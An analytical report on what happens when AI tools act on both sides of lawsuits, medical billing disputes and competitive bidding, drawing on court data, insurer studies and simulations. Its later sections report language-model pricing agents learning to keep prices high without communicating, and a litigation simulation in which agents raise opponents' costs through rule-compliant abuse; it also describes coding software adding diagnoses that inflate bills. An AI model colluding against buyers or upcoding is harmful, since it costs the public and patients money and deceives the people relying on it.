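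This evidence does not measure how many lawsuits AI caused, because everyone gained access to the same tools at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the self-represented share had stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades, then rose mainly in fields where writing the complaint is much of the work. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest year before AI. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of this, though some of the rise may have other causes.

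### Better-looking complaints, no better results

More filing would be a clear gain if it helped people with good claims to win. Cohen-Sasson tested this in *The New Pro Se* by linking the text of complaints to what later happened in the cases. He first confirmed, using about 2.8 million filings, that the overall share of plaintiffs representing themselves had risen from 11.3 to 16.9 percent. He then examined 12,842 complaints by such plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a broad category of claims under other federal statutes.

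He measured AI use by writing style, flagging complaints that scored high on a combination of even sentence length, words that AI models favour and varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints but only 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, perhaps because a form leaves less room for AI prose or makes it harder to detect.

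The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among freely written complaints whose cases had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. Of the flagged cases, 48 percent ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4 percent in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

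The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many recent cases were still open, and early dismissals are the first to enter the data. Some people wrote in the flagged style before ChatGPT existed, so the flagged group includes complaints written without AI. Even a perfect detector wouldn't show that AI made a complaint worse, because people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI, or AI may persuade people to file claims they would otherwise have dropped. Cohen-Sasson suggests both explanations, and also that AI may supply citations more readily than the specific facts that make a claim plausible. If the last explanation is right, the extra citations add to the judge's reading without adding evidence.

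Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes over time. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share dismissed rose from about 60 to 63 percent and the share settled from about 20 to 23 percent. This is consistent with Cohen-Sasson, because AI-written complaints could do somewhat worse than others in the same years without moving the overall average much. Neither study judged whether the right party won, so the stable outcomes don't show that the decisions were accurate.

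### What defendants do, and how injury claims settle

Both studies observe AI use only in complaints, which plaintiffs write, and there is much less evidence on defendants. Engstrom and Gelbach cite a 2018 survey in which 54 percent of companies had used software-assisted document review, a much narrower tool than a present-day agent. The 23 percent rise in docket entries in cases with lawyers is consistent with lawyers on either side using AI to write more, but the data don't separate the two sides. Some defendants may be slow to adopt AI themselves. Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies face many of the new civil rights, immigration and benefits cases, and that the agencies' costs of responding haven't fallen as plaintiffs' filing costs have.

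Injury claims probably come closer to automation on both sides. Insurers have long used programs such as Colossus to estimate what a claim is worth, and companies such as EvenUp now sell AI-drafted demand letters to plaintiffs' firms. But most injury claims settle, often on confidential terms, so there is little public evidence of what happens when both sides use such software.

Engstrom and Gelbach use an economic model of settlement to study what happens when only the defendant has software that can identify weak claims. Suppose that the defendant is an insurer, a plaintiff who wins receives $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. Half of the claims have a 70 percent chance of winning and half have a 30 percent chance, but nobody can tell them apart, and every plaintiff demands $50,000. The insurer expects to lose $60,000 on an average trial, so it settles every claim. If it then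 buys the software, it will fight the weak claims, which cost it an average of $40,000 each at trial, and still settle the strong ones for $50,000. Plaintiffs with weak claims now expect $20,000 after costs, and half of all claims go to trial instead of none.

This assumes that plaintiffs keep making the same demand. Once their lawyers realise the insurer is sorting claims, they could do better by demanding nearly $80,000 on every claim and accepting that the weak ones will go to trial. If the lawyers buy software as good as the insurer's, they can demand about $70,000 on a strong claim and $30,000 on a weak one. The insurer would rather pay either figure than go to trial, so every claim settles at a price that reflects its strength. In this case, automating the second side improves the result.

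AI estimates of a claim's value help the two sides settle only if the estimates roughly agree. The plaintiff will accept no less than the award it expects minus its cost of trial, and the insurer will pay no more than the award it expects plus its own cost. If the award would be $100,000 and trial would cost each side $10,000, they can settle as long as the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 20 percentage points above the insurer's. If AI cuts the cost of trial to $2,500 each, that limit falls to five points. Cheaper litigation therefore makes settlement harder unless the estimates also converge, and a program trained on an insurer's files may value a claim very differently from one trained on a plaintiffs' firm's successful cases.

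### Do litigating agents learn to abuse procedure?

Simulations can show what both sides do, which court records so far can't. Sanket Badhe's *LegalSim* lets litigants choose among 13 moves, including requesting documents, filing a motion, asking for sanctions, offering to settle and starting a new proceeding such as a bankruptcy. Coded rules determine which moves are available. For instance, a bankruptcy filing blocks motions and document requests for 60 steps. The simulated judge, which has a more permissive and a stricter version, grants requests and punishes misconduct at random.

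Badhe compared four kinds of player. The first followed a hand-written script. The second was a language model, GPT-4o, that chose each move without training for the task. The third learned which general tactic to try, such as delay, and used the language model to choose the specific move. The fourth was a small neural network that learned its moves by trial and error.

Badhe also gave each player an "exploit score", meant to capture legal but harmful tactics. The score rises when the opponent's fees and procedural burden are large relative to the player's own, and when a player with a weak case makes settlement offers. A smaller component is for avoiding sanctions. Badhe flagged any game that scored 0.6 or more. This threshold is low, because two evenly matched parties with equal fees and equally heavy burdens would each score almost 0.6 before either made an offer.

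| Player | Win rate | Rating from games against all players | Exploit score as plaintiff | Exploit score as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74% | −97.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Learned tactics with language model | 57% | 99.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Language model alone | 43% | 95.9 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Hand-written script | 25% | −97.9 | 40.0 | 8.3 |

The trained network has the highest win rate, but in the rating based on games between all the players, it is nearly tied with the script for last place. In those games it had an advantage only over the script, probably because Badhe trained it for 300 games against the script alone and then stopped its learning. It never trained against another player that was also learning, so *LegalSim* doesn't test whether two agents that adapt to each other drift towards abuse. Badhe nevertheless presents the exploits as emerging from play between agents.

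The exploit scores also don't support the idea that learning produces abuse. The script, which learned nothing, scored highest by far, and the two players that learned scored lowest, even though the network was rewarded in training for increasing the opponent's burden. The untrained language model's high score is more interesting, since a litigant can use such a model without training it. But exploit scores depend on ratios that become very large when a player spends little, so the model's high score may reflect the formula more than its tactics.

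Badhe's figures don't support his claim that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploit scores. The average score was about 24.6 when the judge rarely imposed sanctions and 25.7 when the judge nearly always did. The simulation does show that a player can stay within the coded rules at every step while the opponent's costs rise. In one recorded game, a player did this by alternating moderate document requests with settlement offers. Rules that check one filing at a time can miss this pattern, whether a person or an AI agent produces it.

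### More access, and more for judges to read

The strongest evidence of a benefit is that more people now reach a settlement. According to Shah and Levy, self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is around two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Some settlements may be token payments, and some of these people might once have hired a lawyer. Still, if even a minority of the new settlements compensate people who would otherwise have received nothing, cheap drafting has helped people whom decades of concern about access to justice had not.

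The benefit of easier filing doesn't seem to go mainly to the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Ordinary plaintiffs may also have been losing ground before AI made filing easier. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, interprets recent trends in win rates and damages as signs that American civil justice increasingly favours the "haves". A tool that helps people file a complaint will not reverse that trend if their opponents have better tools for the rest of the case.

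Courts bear most of the extra work. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990. So far, self-represented cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic. The courts have apparently absorbed the extra filings, but the data can't show whether judges now give each one less attention. Their attention matters because, in the contest model, automating both sides restores the stronger case's advantage only if the judge still reads carefully. Shah and Levy see a possible arms race, in which the parties file more and more without resolving more disputes. Their figures so far could reflect the early stage of such an escalation, but they could also reflect people making arguments that they couldn't make before.

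Courts have responded mainly by regulating how people use AI. In 2023, individual judges began issuing standing orders, some of which require litigants to disclose AI use or certify that a person has checked the filing. Judges have also fined lawyers for invented citations, as in the Alabama case that R Street describes. Recent rulings that protect AI chats from discovery leave these duties in place. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* notes that courts can still punish false citations and unchecked filings. The New York court that protected the defendant's prompts also warned that AI use "cannot go unfettered".

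There is little evidence that these orders and fines have changed behaviour. The share of complaints containing AI-generated text kept rising as they accumulated, but that doesn't show they failed, because most of them target careless use of AI rather than all use. A better test would compare the rate of false citations in courts with and without a disclosure order. Judges adopted the orders at different times, so such a study should be possible, but none seems to have been published. Even if these measures prevented careless use, they would not limit the number of filings, because an agent can check every citation and still file a hundred accurate motions.

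Older defences against excessive filing work poorly against the new plaintiffs. Courts can require people who file repeatedly to ask permission before suing again, but 79 percent of the flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before. Federal law also requires judges to dismiss frivolous suits by people whose filing fees they have waived, but these people are now a smaller share of self-represented plaintiffs. Raising the current $405 filing fee would discourage weak claims, but also strong ones.

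Courts could also expand their own capacity. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court, and letting judges use more AI themselves. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), which models a Chinese civil trial with AI agents as plaintiff, defendant and judge, shows one way judges could use it. After the main stages, the system writes a structured summary for use later in the trial, because the full transcript would bring in repetition and noise. Similar summaries could save a human judge a great deal of reading. But if a summary left out a decisive fact, the party who had raised it would have to notice and object, which would require access to the summary.

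## What has AI on both sides done to medical claims?

Hospitals and health insurers both say they have bought AI to deal with each other, so medical claims show more of a two-sided contest than court records do. Claims data also record the money involved, so researchers can see whether bills are rising. But they seldom show whether a person or a machine chose the diagnosis on a bill or decided to cut the payment.

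### One claim, step by step

Suppose a woman with employer insurance gives birth, loses more blood than usual and goes home two days later. An "ambient scribe", software that listens to conversations between staff and patients, drafts her clinical notes. Coding software then finds a fall in hemoglobin in her lab results and proposes acute posthemorrhagic anemia as a secondary diagnosis, which can raise the payment. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association cites a 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents, of whom 60 percent were testing or using ambient scribes and 45 percent were testing or using autonomous coding. Because those figures include tests, software presumably coded a much smaller share of bills on its own.

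PHTI estimates that AI scribes, which are meant to reduce doctors' paperwork, save each doctor only about two hours a year. The effect on revenue can be larger. After adopting a scribe, clinics and emergency departments at one health system billed more visits at the two highest levels, which brought in an average of $1,004 more per provider per month. That figure comes from a report on one vendor's product, so it may not be typical.

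The insurer's software then compares the anemia diagnosis with the rest of the claim. State insurance regulators, who ran the 2024 survey that Stanford HAI cites, also found that 84 percent of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, and 56 percent used it to help decide which care was necessary enough to pay for. These are percentages of insurers, not claims, so an insurer that uses AI to sort one kind of request counts the same as one that runs every bill through it.

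For a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*, the Stanford researchers also reviewed the tools AI vendors offer online. Those sold to insurers often check whether a request meets the coverage rules, then draft a recommendation and a letter. Those sold to hospitals mostly gather records and fill in forms, and some write appeals. The review relied on vendors' descriptions of their products, and the researchers say there is still little solid evidence of how much these tools are used or how well they work.

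When an insurer refuses care on medical grounds, a person usually has to approve the refusal, and the law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. But that professional may see only a summary prepared by AI, and Stanford HAI worries that the summary suggests the answer in advance. An insurer that accepts the mother's claim but pays the lower rate may avoid even this review. According to the American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), some insurers' automated systems reduce payments without anyone looking at the medical record.

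The hospital can then have an AI agent draft an appeal, usually for a staff member to approve. The mother normally can't appeal the rate herself. If the insurer had refused coverage altogether, she could have appealed to an outside reviewer. There is little public evidence on whether such reviewers use AI.

In this claim, AI does much of the reading and drafting for both sides, while people still sign many of the decisions. Neither side can easily tell how much the other uses AI. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used it, according to Stanford HAI. Spending figures don't help much either. Roy and S K cite a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put 2025 spending on healthcare AI at roughly $1 billion for health systems and about $50 million for insurers. Yet UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, so the survey probably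 misses much of what insurers build for themselves.

PHTI found no evidence so far that AI has reduced the average cost of a claim once the price of the software is included. Its figures for prior authorization suggest why. Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If AI halved both sides' costs but doubled the number of rounds, they would spend as much as before, and the patient might wait longer.

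### What the Blue Cross studies measured

The most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of AI coding comes from the insurers. In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published an analysis of hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, using data from plans with about 62 million members. It classed a stay as complex if the bill listed complications or other illnesses that raised the payment. It compared what the plans spent in the final year of that period with what they would have spent if the share of complex stays had remained at its earlier level.

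Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays and receives $6,000 more for a complex stay than for a simple one. If the complex share rises from 50 to 54 percent, the method attributes the additional revenue from 40 more complex stays, $240,000, to "coding intensity". It removes the effect of rising prices but can't separate more thorough coding from sicker patients. The complex share would also reach 54 percent if the hospital began treating 74 of its 500 simple cases as outpatients, leaving 500 complex stays out of 926.

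The association therefore looked for diagnoses that had risen without a matching rise in treatment. It chose anemia after childbirth, because claims data reliably show whether a patient received a blood transfusion. Births are also a good test because few can move to outpatient care. The table shows the share of maternity stays with each entry, for hospitals where the diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent and for the rest. The last column divides diagnoses by transfusions.

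| Hospitals | Period | Anemia diagnosis | Transfusion | Diagnoses per transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in diagnoses | Spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| Fast growth in diagnoses | Early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10.3 |
| Other hospitals | Spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 7.2 |
| Other hospitals | Early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 7.5 |

Diagnoses tripled at the fast-growing hospitals, while transfusions rose 50% from a very low level. But most patients with this diagnosis evidently went without a transfusion even in 2022, before hospitals had much generative AI. The fast-growing hospitals also started with a much lower diagnosis rate than the others, which suggests that some of them had been missing cases. Catching up can't explain the whole increase, since by 2025 they recorded the diagnosis 50% more often than the other hospitals.

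One Blue Cross plan went further and read patients' charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases it audited met established clinical criteria. This is the best evidence in the analysis that some of the new diagnoses were wrong, although the plan picked an extreme example and had its own obstetrician judge the charts.

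None of these figures shows that AI was responsible, because the claims don't record whether software suggested a diagnosis. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* relies on public announcements by hospitals and vendors to make the link to AI. After one hospital announced its switch to AI, a measure of complexity there rose by 6.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the same state. The analysts then found hospitals across the country with patterns like those of known AI users, and estimated that about $663 million in inpatient spending may be tied to AI coding tools. They linked at least another $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to more aggressive coding. Where the analysts inferred AI use from a sharp rise in complex coding, the estimate will include hospitals that achieved the same rise with consultants or more staff.

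Coding was also intensifying before these tools existed. The association's own brief cites a study that found the same mismatch between payments and severity from 2012 to 2016 and a federal inspector's report on a rise in costly Medicare stays from 2014 to 2019. AI may have accelerated an old practice, but estimates of its effect should exclude the growth that would have happened anyway.

The $942 million estimate that Wilkins reported comes from a second analysis, in September 2026, and covers 2023 to 2025. About 70 percent of it came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The example was again anemia, but after major bowel surgery. The September estimate covers some of the same period as the March figures, so adding them would count some spending twice.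 Blue Cross plans cover about one in three Americans, so $942 million is a little over $8 per member for the whole period. AI may be a fast-growing source of hospital costs, but labor and supplies still account for more of the increase, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The insurers' representatives are more cautious than the insurers' headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, said that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools play "a role". His colleague Razia Hashmi said there may be "an element of correct coding", but she thought upcoding (billing for a more serious condition than the patient had) was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

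### How hospitals and billing firms reply

The American Hospital Association attributes the rise mainly to sicker patients. By its figures, the standard index of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024, as the population aged and simpler cases moved out of hospital. The index is weak evidence for this, because hospitals' own coding determines it, so it would also rise if AI added diagnoses. The association's point about simpler cases is stronger, because the insurers' method would count that shift as a change in coding.

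The hospital association also accuses insurers of objecting to thorough coding when it raises hospital bills but benefiting from it in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private plans more for members with more recorded illnesses. It cites an official estimate from 2025 that insurers' upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. That doesn't excuse hospitals, but it suggests that organizations tend to record more diagnoses when they gain from doing so.

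Cheryl Ericson, who works for a firm that advises hospitals on billing, disputes the anemia example in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. Official coding rules let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, treatment, extra nursing or a longer stay. The rules don't require a transfusion, and the initial treatment for heavy bleeding after birth is drugs and fluids. She concedes that some consultants have stretched the definition and that some hospitals may over-report the condition. Her objection weakens the claim that a diagnosis without a transfusion is false, but it does less to explain why diagnoses tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others under the same rules.

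LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that firms selling coding software argue that it corrects years of incomplete records and that the billing system is at fault. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without changing the patient's care.

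Both sides could therefore be right about the same bill. Each payment category's price is based on the average cost of its patients. If software correctly moves milder cases into a higher category, the average cost there falls, but the hospital keeps receiving the old price until someone revises it. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally supported such revisions. Lower prices would recover the money without a dispute over each diagnosis, but they would also reduce payments to hospitals that had not changed their coding.

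### Arbitration over surprise bills

Some disputes over price do reach an outside decider under the No Surprises Act. Since 2022, this federal law has protected most insured patients from large bills when they receive emergency care outside their insurer's network, or when an out-of-network doctor treats them at an in-network hospital. The patient pays roughly what they would have paid for in-network care. The doctor and the insurer then have 30 business days to negotiate over the rest, after which either can take the dispute to arbitration.

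The Act uses final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose an insurer offers $400 for an emergency scan, the doctor asks for $1,000, and the arbitrator thinks the scan is worth $650. The insurer's figure is closer, so the doctor gets $400. If she had asked for $850, her figure would have been closer and she would have received it. An extreme demand is therefore more likely to lose under this rule, whereas it could raise the award if the arbitrator were free to split the difference.

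How far it does so depends on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator. Suppose both believe that the arbitrator's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $1,000. If the insurer offers $400 and the doctor asks for $1,000, each wins half the time and the doctor receives $700 on average. Asking for $900 would win her 58 percent of cases but lower her average to about $692, and asking for $1,100 would lower it by the same amount. The insurer faces the same trade-off in reverse, so neither side gains by changing its offer. If both could narrow the range to between $600 and $800, their best offers would move to those figures. AI tools that learned from past awards could in principle bring the two sides closer in this way, perhaps close enough to settle.

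Providers won about 85 percent of the decisions in 2024, whereas in this simple model the two sides win equally often. Insurers usually offer close to their median in-network rate, and arbitrators evidently often consider that too low. Federal agencies first told arbitrators to give this rate special weight, but a court in Texas struck down the instruction after doctors sued. Providers also choose which disputes to file, so they can leave out the ones they expect to lose.

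The agencies had planned for about 17,000 disputes a year, but parties filed about 2.2 million in 2025. Many don't belong in the system, for instance because state law covers the claim or the filer missed a deadline. Arbitrators have found roughly a fifth of closed disputes ineligible. They may miss others, because an arbitration firm is paid only if it decides a dispute and so has little reason to look hard for grounds to reject it.

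Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the system had cost about $5 billion by the end of 2024, including fees and payments above usual network rates. Part of that sum is waste, and part is income for doctors, who would say that insurers had underpaid them. The cost runs counter to the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that the Act would lower premiums by 0.5 to 1 percent.

Insurers have sued to stop some of these filings, and one of their main targets is HaloMD, a company that handles the disputes for doctors. In July 2025, Anthem Blue Cross, a Californian insurer owned by Elevance Health, sued HaloMD and several providers, accusing them of pushing ineligible disputes into arbitration. A federal judge dismissed the suit, as KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* noted. The dismissal doesn't establish that the disputes were eligible,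 but it leaves insurers more dependent on objecting to each filing as it arrives, since the Act lets courts overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as fraud.

### Did AI cause the flood of disputes?

Nobody has measured how much of this filing AI does. The federal data list the filer, the service and the winner, but filers don't have to report the tools they used. Companies that file in bulk and insurers that respond in bulk may well use AI. But ordinary software can also complete the same form thousands of times, so a large volume from one filer is not evidence of an AI agent.

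The timing suggests that disputes first surged for reasons other than AI. Parties filed about 90,000 disputes between April and September 2022, roughly five times what the agencies had expected for a full year, and ChatGPT did not appear until that November. AI may have contributed to the growth since then, but that growth also followed the news that doctors usually won.

A rough calculation can compare the two influences. From 2024, each side paid a nonrefundable administrative fee of $115, and the loser also paid the arbitrator. Suppose the arbitrator charges $500. A provider should file if the extra payment at stake, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the sum of the $115 fee, the cost of preparing the case, and $500 times the chance of losing. The table shows the smallest extra payment worth pursuing.

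| Chance that the provider wins | Preparing the case costs $100 | Preparing the case costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $930 | $750 |
| 85% | $341 | $235 |

Cutting the cost of preparation by 90 percent makes somewhat smaller disputes worth filing. Raising the chance of winning from 50 to 85 percent makes a much larger difference, even if filings are still prepared by hand. Providers can also spread the fees by combining similar claims in one dispute. Cheap AI filing would therefore add disputes, but the high win rate would produce a great many without it.

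The fees put more pressure on the insurer than on the provider. With an 85 percent chance of losing, an insurer that contests even a small claim can expect to pay $540 in fees on top of any award. It would often save money by offering more during the negotiation. Insurers may hold out because a reputation for generous settlements would encourage other doctors to leave their networks, which pay lower rates. If that is the main reason, AI agents that lowered insurers' own costs would not make them settle.

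Federal agencies changed the fees in a 2026 rule. Fees can discourage filing whether or not AI does the work. At an 85 percent win rate, each dollar added to the administrative fee raises the smallest amount worth disputing by about $1.18. But an increase large enough to stop most filings would also leave doctors without a remedy for small underpayments. A charge for ineligible filings alone would be better targeted, provided that someone other than the arbitration firm had a reason to identify them.

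### What patients gain and lose

Patients have little part in most of these disputes, but they pay for them. In the example of the birth, the anemia diagnosis might add $3,000 to the price of the stay. If the mother owes 20 percent of the bill and hasn't reached her annual limit, she pays another $600 for the same care. Insurers' higher spending also pushes up everyone's premiums. In September 2026, Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency, warned that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, though he expects it to save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

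A wrong diagnosis can also persist after the bill is settled. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that automates healthcare administration, told CNBC that AI-generated diagnoses can become part of a patient's medical record and that people may trust them too much. A later doctor who reads that a patient once had a serious hemorrhage has no way of knowing that software inferred it from one laboratory value. The insurer may reduce the payment without correcting the record, because its dispute with the hospital is over money.

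The most promising gain is faster approval of care that nobody seriously disputes. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, a system from the health services company Optum checked each prescription request against the insurer's rules as the doctor made it. Optum reported 68 percent fewer denials for missing information and 88 percent fewer appeals. Optum was measuring its own product, but the result is plausible because software can easily find an incomplete form. A fall in appeals is harder to interpret when the disagreement is medical. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physical therapy and learns at once that the insurer will approve 12. A busy doctor may accept the 12, and if the patient needed 18, the problem won't appear in the counts of denials or appeals.

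Patients might gain more from appeals they can write themselves. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied in-network claims in 2023. The appeal rate for prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage is higher, at 12 percent, but that still leaves 88 of every 100 unchallenged. If a quarter of those 88 were wrong, 22 mistakes would go uncorrected, more than twice as many as the appeals put right.

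Companies such as Counterforce Health now offer AI tools that read a denial letter and draft an appeal. Stateline, a state policy news service, described patients using such tools against insurers that face lawsuits over their own algorithms. Most of these patients would otherwise have had no help, so automating the weaker side's work could correct wrongful denials that now stand. But no study seems to have compared how often patients win with and without the tools. Patients who seek out the tools may also be better at handling paperwork than those who give up after the first letter.

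Appeal software could encourage insurers to deny more claims. Stanford HAI points out that some tools use an insurer's past behavior to predict which denials are worth appealing. If an insurer rejects nearly every appeal over a certain treatment, the software will mark those denials as not worth appealing, and the insurer will benefit from its refusals. Hospitals are less likely to give up in this way if appeals are cheaper. At the $57 that HFMA reported for a manual appeal, a hospital needs about a 19 percent chance of success to justify contesting a $300 denial. If an AI agent can file the appeal for $5, a 2 percent chance is enough.

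## Do automated bidders learn to stop competing?

Unlike hospitals and insurers, rival bidders can all profit by competing less, at the public buyer's expense. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) puts public procurement at about 12 percent of GDP in OECD countries and cites an OECD estimate that eliminating bid rigging could lower procurement prices by 20 percent or more. That estimate concerns firms that conspire, but pricing software might let bidders reach similarly high prices without conspiring.

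### Why rivals might hold a high price

Suppose a city awards a similar road-repair contract every month, and two firms can each do the work for $80,000. The city will pay at most $100,000 and takes the lowest sealed bid. If the firms bid against each other only once, neither can safely bid $100,000, because the other could bid $99,900 and win. Each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $80,000. The city gets a good price without knowing what the work costs.

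Firms that bid against each other repeatedly can earn more by keeping their bids high than by undercutting each other. Suppose two firms compete for a contract every month, and the work would cost either of them $80,000. If both bid $100,000 and a coin toss decides the winner, each makes an average profit of $10,000 a month. A firm that bids slightly less wins that month's contract for certain and makes about $20,000, but if its rival then bids competitively every month, neither firm profits from later contracts.

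Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a firm values later rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that there is no next round. Holding the price is worth

10,000 + 10,000δ + 10,000δ² + … = 10,000/(1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth $20,000, so holding the price pays when 10,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 20,000, which means δ ≥ 1/2. More generally, let D be a firm's profit in the round when it undercuts, C its profit per round from holding the price, and N its profit per round under ordinary competition. Holding pays when

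C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

Firms that bid every month meet this condition easily. Even with a 10 percent chance each month that the contracts stop, δ is close to 0.9. With n equal bidders, each wins one contract in n, and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for five bidders. But the formula only shows that a high price can last once the firms have reached it. They still have to settle on that price without talking, and notice when someone bids below it.

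*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* adds the chance ρ that a rival detects the undercutting. In the road-repair example, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 if detection is certain and about 0.91 if the chance of detection is one in ten. An AI agent that reads every award notice could raise ρ and so make a high price easier to sustain.

### Learning programs and German petrol stations

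In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that software could reach high prices by trial and error. Their simulated firms set prices by Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to the high price over several periods. This retaliation is important evidence that the programs had learned not to compete, because a high price alone could mean that they had not finished learning. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, far longer than a firm could experiment with real customers.

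The best field evidence on the effect of rival sellers both adopting pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. In local markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one appeared to adopt the software but rose by 28 percent when both did, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with software gradually learning not to undercut. The researchers tried to correct for other changes stations may have made when they adopted, but some may remain. Petrol stations also post their prices publicly and change them several times a day, so they can detect and respond to a price cut much faster than bidders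 for public contracts can.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two competing firms each had a GPT-4 agent told to maximise long-run profit. A formula simulated the customers. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and kept notes, much like the agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92.

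Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Agents given the first prompt, which repeatedly stressed the importance of profit, earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents given the second, which included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, still charged $1.69 on average. When one agent of each kind competed, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one reminded about lower prices charged less than the other and earned more. In February 2026, after two years of progress in the models, a rerun of the first prompt with GPT-5.2 still produced an average price of $1.79.

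The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid a price war. The notes rarely mentioned price wars, and when they did, it was nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, as Calvano's programs had.

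If agents behaved as the formula predicts, making them less patient should lower prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this with agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at $1.80, two told to ignore the future settled at the competitive price of $1.47, and a mixed pair settled at $1.62. When Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, prices barely changed. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, so this weaker instruction may not have made the agents any less willing to hold a high price.

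*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also varied the number of sellers. It compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison makes the five-seller price look only 3 percent too high. The table instead uses competitive prices recalculated from the paper's demand formula.

| Patient AI sellers | Final price | Competitive price for that number | Excess |
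|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the price that a monopolist owning all three would charge. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, so the price reported for them is the lowest in the final period, averaged over ten runs. Adding sellers seems to lower the price, but with five it was still noticeably too high.

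Mixing different kinds of software lowered prices more. When a language-model agent faced a Q-learning program, prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the program was still learning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that the Q-learning program could not interpret the other agent's attempts to establish a high price. Mixing two sizes of the same language model made little difference, and prices remained 21 percent above the competitive level.

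Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market closer to a public tender, in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. The outcome depended heavily on what information the agents received. When pairs of agents received every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each period, they kept prices well above cost. When they received summaries of their own results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods, they drove prices close to the lowest available.

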